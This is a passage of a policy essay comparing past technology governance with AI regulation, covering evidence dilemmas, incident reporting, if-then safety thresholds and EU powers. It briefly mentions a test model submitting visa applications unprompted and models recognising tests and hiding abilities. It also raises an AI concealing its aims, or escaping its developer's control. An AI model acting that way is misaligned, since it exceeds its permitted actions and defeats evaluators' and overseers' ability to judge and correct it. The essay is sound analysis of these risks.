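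Unlike the NIH, the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed in advance how to change their rules. Expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990, and a two-thirds majority could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without each country having to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and financial help.

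The 1987 agreement was worth making, but the reviews were essential, because under the original limits the amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have continued to rise. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well.

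It helped that chemical companies could make substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had said before the treaty that it could develop them within several years if regulation created a market. The company could then expect to earn money from selling the substitutes.

### Particle colliders

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, a few people worried that the machines could destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision would create either a particle of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more strange matter, or a small black hole that swallowed the planet.

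The usual reply is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Physicists used this kind of argument to calculate that the chance of a disaster from strange matter was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who helped assess the LHC said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster was below 10^-40.

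Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A be the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second part is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

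A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. The RHIC calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of at least one error about 3 in 1,000. Physicists can make such mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

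The argument for RHIC's safety had a flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. They corrected for this effect and found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then ask how unlikely a disaster would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives out of the 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume the chance is that low without a further argument.

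This seems too demanding. A mistake in an argument for safety is not in itself evidence of danger, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, their limit on the risk was lower than the original. But by the formula, 10^-40 is still far too small to take at face value. The best way to reduce the risk of error is to find separate arguments, as the LHC's assessors did, which helps much more than making a single argument's estimate more precise. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their flaws are independent, both will fail only one time in a million.

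Both colliders ran without causing a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the risk assessments were good, because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to learn from it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and uses right-handed sugars in DNA. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror bacteria", which would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack them. An escaped strain could then spread through people, animals and plants.

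Nobody has tested this on a mirror bacterium, because none exists, and the scientists thought making one would take at least a decade. It was unclear, for example, whether such bacteria would find enough food, although some nutrients have no handedness. The 38 scientists, several of whom had previously wanted to create mirror cells, asked that nobody do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not ask for a ban on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

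Other scientists took up the warning about mirror life, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports. Researchers discussed it in 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (June 2026) described scientists still campaigning to ban or heavily restrict the research.

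*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone opposes creating mirror life, but that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Scientists still have to decide how close to a living mirror cell their research may come. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Critics worry that restrictions meant to prevent an organism that may never exist will also limit useful chemistry.

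By November 2026 there was also a possible way to detect mirror life, according to *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026). Detection could help enforce a ban or warn of an escape, though it wouldn't stop bacteria that had already spread. Scientists raised the alarm before anyone had a product to defend, about as early as Collingridge could have hoped for, but it is too early to call the case a success.

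### How AI compares

The table gives a rough comparison of the four cases with AI, as each stood when people had to decide.

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Substitutes | Commercial value | Could the harm be undone? | How fast evidence arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories, mostly with public funding | Weakened bacteria | Small at first | Perhaps not after an escape | A few years |
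| CFCs | A few large producers, many governments | Yes, within years | Large | Yes, over decades | Months after the treaty |
| Colliders | One or two laboratories | None | Almost none | No | Mostly available beforehand |
| Mirror bacteria | Few laboratories at present | Mirror molecules made without cells | Small so far | Probably not | Slow, with no organism to test |
| Advanced AI | A few leading companies, many followers | Only for some uses | Very large | Not for a permanent loss of control | Fast on abilities, slow on loss of control |

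AI has a few of the features that helped in the earlier cases. Some of the people building it have warned about its risks, and only a few companies can build the most powerful systems. Restricting a model's release is also easier to reverse than releasing it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is some reason to start with strict rules and relax them later, as regulators did with recombinant DNA. But a pause in AI could do far more harm than the seven-month pause between Berg's letter and Asilomar if it delayed important medical advances.

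The commercial pressure in AI is much greater. Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work as well on controversies that involve economic self-interest, and notes that scientists in the 1970s reached agreement before lasting opposition had formed. No single public funder has the power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists. CFC producers also had a lot of money at stake, but they could sell a substitute, whereas no safer product does everything people want from advanced AI.

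A rule for AI is also harder to write than a rule for CFCs. A tonne of a particular CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, so governments could set a limit in tonnes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, which group many different abilities under one name. The harm depends on how people use those abilities, and a rule for AI as a whole can easily cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

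The ozone hole was a visible warning that came while people could still repair the damage. Some dangers from AI, such as cyberattacks, may also become visible in time, but a system that was hiding its aims might give no warning. Large companies and many users already depend on AI, which makes it harder to control, while the systems that worry people most do not exist yet or exist only inside companies, which makes their effects hard to predict. Governments therefore face both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is a version of the same problem.

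The collider case also differs from AI in the size of the estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, so the possibility of a flawed argument matters less. That possibility can still change some estimates. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at 0.12%, but the sceptic accepts a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 5% if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.36%, three times as high. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Someone whose argument gives a 95% chance of extinction, but who sees a 20% chance that it is flawed and would put the risk at 10% if so, should estimate 78% overall.

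### Famous successes are a selected sample

People remember Asilomar and Montreal because they seem to have gone well, so lessons from them may be too optimistic. Good results can also come from luck. If scientists had taken three gambles that each carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would be a 73% chance that all three turned out fine. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that, with both recombinant DNA and the colliders, people may have assessed the dangers well or may have taken a perilous step and been lucky.

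Caution can also do harm, which a list of successes leaves out. The same work cites estimates that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear power accident, will eventually have killed about 4,000 people, while pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 in 2010 alone. Fear of reactors probably increased deaths wherever it kept coal plants open.

The response to leaded petrol began much like Asilomar but proved too lax. In 1925, after workers making the additive had died, its American producer suspended sales and the government called a conference of experts. A committee found no good reason to ban the additive but recommended further study, and sales resumed. For decades, Robert Kehoe, whose work the industry funded, did much of that research. Genus and Stirling describe how his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars,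 stopped in 2021.

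## How AI policy is made before the evidence is in

People went on breathing fumes from leaded petrol while officials waited for better research. Governments now have to make decisions about AI with even less evidence. Bengio and colleagues argue that a government that acts too early may adopt useless or harmful measures and then find them hard to remove, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This problem, known as the evidence dilemma, arises because AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect.

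The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts released in July, puts more weight on the harm of waiting. The panel writes that policymakers need evidence for important decisions, but that decisions may come too late if they wait for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in the announcement of the report that this harm is growing (United Nations, 2026). The two groups' agreement is not independent confirmation, since Yoshua Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the earlier report. Still, there is evidence that AI advances faster than lawmaking. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 35 to 500 over the three years that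 a major law might take.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added some during the negotiations, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

The Act also shows how an early rule can become outdated. Officials presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This was a reasonable proxy for a model's ability when developers improved their models mainly by training them with more computing power. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also get large improvements by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which the threshold does not count. The Commission can change the number without a new law, so this particular mistake would be fairly easy to correct.

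### Who benefits from a demand for proof

Some people who ask for more evidence may mainly want to delay action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the phrase "evidence-based policy" has been used as a delaying tactic before. Defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s used such language to play down the urgency of action and protect their industries. A very high standard of proof also leads governments to neglect the dangers that are hardest to study, whatever the motives of the people who demand it.

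AI companies hold much of the evidence governments would need. They know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their unreleased models behave. When a company opposes a rule because the danger is unproven, others may be unable to prove the danger without that company's information.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already existed. Much of the evidence about loss of control over AI does not exist yet, even inside AI companies. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is irreplaceable, and conclude that regulation should first aim to produce it. They set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea, the EU, the UK and the US could all do much more.

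Others worry more about rules based on speculation. A rule against a danger that nobody has observed still has downsides, and if the danger never appears, nobody can tell whether the rule prevented it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 partly because he thought it was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose information. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because of a different objection. According to Fortune (2026), he said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

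People with either worry can support cheap measures that produce evidence and are easy to reverse. They disagree about dangers that would produce evidence only when the harm occurs.

### The value of waiting

Waiting is sensible when a government expects to learn something useful and loses little in the meantime. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion, and there is a 20% chance that the danger it addresses is real and the rule would prevent a $100 billion loss. Adopting it now has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 100 − 10, or $10 billion. If a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, the government could wait and adopt the rule only if it is, for an expected net benefit of 0.2 × (100 − 10), or $18 billion. The extra $8 billion comes from the 80% chance of saving the $10 billion that an unnecessary rule would cost.

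This assumes that the delay does no damage. Let d be the share of the loss that becomes impossible to prevent during the year. In billions of dollars, waiting is then worth

0.2 × (100(1 − d) − 10) = 18 − 20d.

If d is more than 40%, the government should act now, even though it would know for certain in a year. During that year, for example, a developer might publish a dangerous model for anyone to download.

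Waiting has no advantage if nobody learns anything, so its benefit also depends on how likely the research is to settle the question. Suppose that chance is only 50%, and the government will adopt the rule a year late if the question isn't settled. Waiting is then worth 14 − 20d, and the government should act now if d is more than 20%.

Acting early is more attractive when the rule is easy to undo. Suppose the government could repeal the rule after a year and recover $6 billion of its cost if the danger turned out not to be real. Acting now would then be worth 10 + 0.8 × 6, or $14.8 billion. Even if the research were certain to settle the question, waiting would be better only if d were below 16%.

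In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back from an irreversible step. Their example was developing a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. People sometimes use this idea to argue against regulating AI too soon. But publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is harder to reverse than most rules, so the idea is often a reason to delay the release instead. It is a reason to delay a rule when the rule would be hard to reverse, for example because it would drive an industry abroad permanently.

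### Measures that produce evidence

Waiting to regulate AI is useful only if someone is learning about the risks in the meantime, so governments have a reason to require reports. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them.

Reports are much more useful when companies pool them. Suppose a certain kind of failure happens once in every 10,000 long tasks done by AI agents. A company that runs 5,000 such tasks has about a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and may well dismiss it as a fluke. Ten such companies together would expect to see five cases, and would have less than a 1% chance of seeing none. Few countries are ready to collect such reports. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*,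 assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

In an embarrassing incident for the US government, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This prompted the first action of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies to report rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such reports are obviously limited, because a company can report only what it notices and may have reasons not to look very hard.

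Outside testing reduces that problem. In June 2026 President Trump signed a revised version of the order he had rejected in May, under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. A month may be enough to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, but not to learn how it behaves after months of use by millions of people.

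The best-known American measure is the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The signatories set no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports those they agreed in December:

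| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

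An outside auditor with access to a company's records could learn a lot that governments do not know. But the companies choose their own auditors and have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check the companies against. Stan also notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

President Trump and large technology companies have signed a "morally binding" accord on frontier AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for federal legislation later. Until then, a company that breaks it risks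 mainly embarrassment.

Governments can also receive plenty of evidence and still be misled by it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit when American agencies consult on AI rules, describes a danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over a decision by supplying more technical material than officials can independently assess. More disclosure would make this worse unless governments also hired people able to assess the material. The United Nations panel reports that even among advanced economies, most lack the technical staff to keep up.

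### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure once a particular danger sign or capability is observed. It lets people agree on a response before they agree on how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a biological weapon can still accept strict safeguards for a model that does, since they expect the safeguards will never be needed.

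Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks rely on if-then commitments. A developer starts with a harm, such as a biological attack, and sets a threshold at the level of ability that would let a model make the harm much more likely. Since tests are imprecise and models improve between them, the developer may also set a lower level as an early warning, as Google does. It tests its models at intervals. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it promised, such as stronger security, limits on who can use the model, or real-time monitoring. Before releasing the model, it assesses how much risk remains.

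Developers sometimes act on these commitments. In 2025, several announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible way to treat doubtful results, because a lack of evidence then leads to more caution.

But the promised responses differ a good deal, as these examples from late 2025 show.

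| Developer | Strictest level | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical": the model could open up new routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a matching standard |
| Meta | "Critical" | Stop development |
| Amazon | A "critical capability threshold" | Do not release the model publicly without suitable safeguards |
| Nvidia | The highest of five risk scores | Carry out a detailed assessment and get approval from an independent committee |

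A company could keep Nvidia's promise without delaying anything for long, whereas keeping OpenAI's or Meta's could require a very large sacrifice. A promise that requires a larger sacrifice offers more protection if the company keeps it, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to decide that its model is just below the threshold.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, days after METR published its own estimate of the company's acceleration, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

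Companies have good reason to count expected progress, because researchers can measure a rate of progress only over a period of time, and the measurement therefore lags behind the current rate. If a company's pace suddenly doubled, a six-month average would show an increase of only 50% after three months and the full doubling only after six. A company that waited for the average to show the full doubling would put its safeguards in place six months late.

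However, outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Anthropic used the rule to declare a threshold met, but another company could use the same freedom to say every year that it did not expect to meet one. A stricter rule would require the company to publish its forecast and its reasons, and would let an outside body trigger the safeguards if that body disagreed.

### How if-then commitments can fail

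A model can pass a threshold between tests without anyone noticing. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and sets its early warning at half the dangerous level of some ability. If the ability doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 between tests, so the company will get a warning before the model becomes dangerous. But if it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8, and a model that was just below the warning level at one test could be well past the danger level by the next. So a safety margin that was wide enough last year may be too narrow this year if progress has sped up. Developers can respond by testing more often or by lowering the warning level, though the latter will produce more false alarms.

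A model can also become more dangerous after its last test, because customers connect it to new tools or find better ways to use it. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose system, so some dangerous abilities will have no threshold.

Even a well-timed test may not predict how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions, models that had done well on medical tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

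A test that misses some dangerous models can still be informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. The test detects this ability 70% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 7%. But if some models can recognise the test and hide what they can do, the detection rate might be only 30%, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 15%. A company would be seriously mistaken to treat either result as proof of safety, and it may not know which detection rate applies.

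AI developers may benefit from the results of the safety tests they run. The United Nations panel observes that developers set their own thresholds without outside verification and largely design their own tests. Assurance that AI is safe therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill". The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders test to common standards.

A company can benefit from this without lying. If its staff run three versions of the 70% test, each with independent errors, and find a plausible reason to rely on the most favourable result, their chance of catching a dangerous model falls to about 34%. The company can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. Sometimes it will have a good reason, since early thresholds were often crude, but outsiders will find it hard to tell when it does.

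Outside testing helps most with this conflict of interest and least with the unreliability of the tests, because a model's behavior can mislead independent evaluators too. Another remedy is to tie safeguards to events the company does not measure, such as a serious incident or a finding by a government institute. Qiao and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want developers to remain able to shut a system down, restore an earlier version or hand control back to people. Those options matter most when a threshold has failed, because they can still work even if people notice the danger late.

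All these weaknesses are reasons to distrust a claim that a model is safe because it has crossed no threshold, but they are a much weaker case against having thresholds, since a company that promised nothing would face the same poor tests and temptations. Another improvement, modeled on the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews, would be to have outside experts revisit the thresholds on a fixed timetable.

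### Powers held in reserve

A government can also pass a law before the evidence is in but use its strongest powers only if the evidence appears. The EU has done this for general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request documents from developers and evaluate their models. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model, or have the developer withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

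Having these powers already in place avoids the years it would take to pass a new law, and has few downsides if the danger never appears. The powers may also have an effect even if the Commission never uses them, because a developer that knows it could face an evaluation has a reason to prepare for one.

The Commission still needs evidence before it can act, which is a weakness of this approach. The more certain officials have to be before they restrict a model, the more the approach resembles waiting. An evaluation could provide the evidence in time if a danger builds up slowly, but if the danger appears suddenly, or a model conceals it during testing, the Commission might have strong powers and no grounds for using them until the harm was done. Recalling a model is also of limited use once people have downloaded it.

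A government can act quickly with powers it already has, but powers designed for another purpose may not fit the danger well. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, his administration used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so they would not stop an American from misusing a model, or a model from escaping its developer's control inside the United States.

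### Defences that help whatever the cause

Some protective measures are worth having even if the feared AI disaster never happens. Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million on backups that it keeps disconnected from its network, and these would save $20 million if its computers failed. If the chance of a failure from ordinary crime, a fire or a faulty update is 6%, the backups save $1.2 million on average, which is more than they cost. The hospital can therefore decide to buy them without estimating the chance of an AI-enabled attack, because they are worth buying even if that chance is zero.

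Bengio and colleagues group such measures by what they do. Some make a shock less likely or less severe, as when DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Others keep vital services going during the shock, help them recover, or reduce the damage next time. Against a cyberattack, a company might require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected machines, restore files from backups, and report the incident so that others can prepare.

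Strengthening one service is often not enough. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because damage to roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. An AI-enabled attack on several services at once, or a fault in a single model that many of them use, could cause similar trouble.

There is little evidence on how well these measures would work against harm from AI, and they receive little money. Bengio and colleagues report that industry-linked initiatives on resilience have announced tens of millions of dollars in funding, while AI developers have announced hundreds of billions for data centres. Backups also would not restore human control over an AI system if people had lost that control permanently.

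### The chance of a blocked release

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a first public release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034.

The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the American export directive, issued two days after the survey closed, did not count as the forecast restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models. The American measures since then do not seem to count either. The September accord is voluntary, the October instruction concerned incident reports, and the December deadlines are for hiring auditors and setting up controls. The apparent lack of a restriction so far is only weak evidence that the forecast was too high, since the experts put the chance of one by 2028 at only one in four.

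The forecast does not count a government suspending a model a week after its release, or privately persuading a company to hold it back. Restrictions on AI are therefore more likely than the forecast's 50%, though the directive shows that they may come after the public already has the model. Some forecasters thought the EU would act first, using the powers it gained in August.

To block a first release, officials also have to know it is coming. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the training threshold. In the United States, the federal government still gets early access to new models only if the developers agree.
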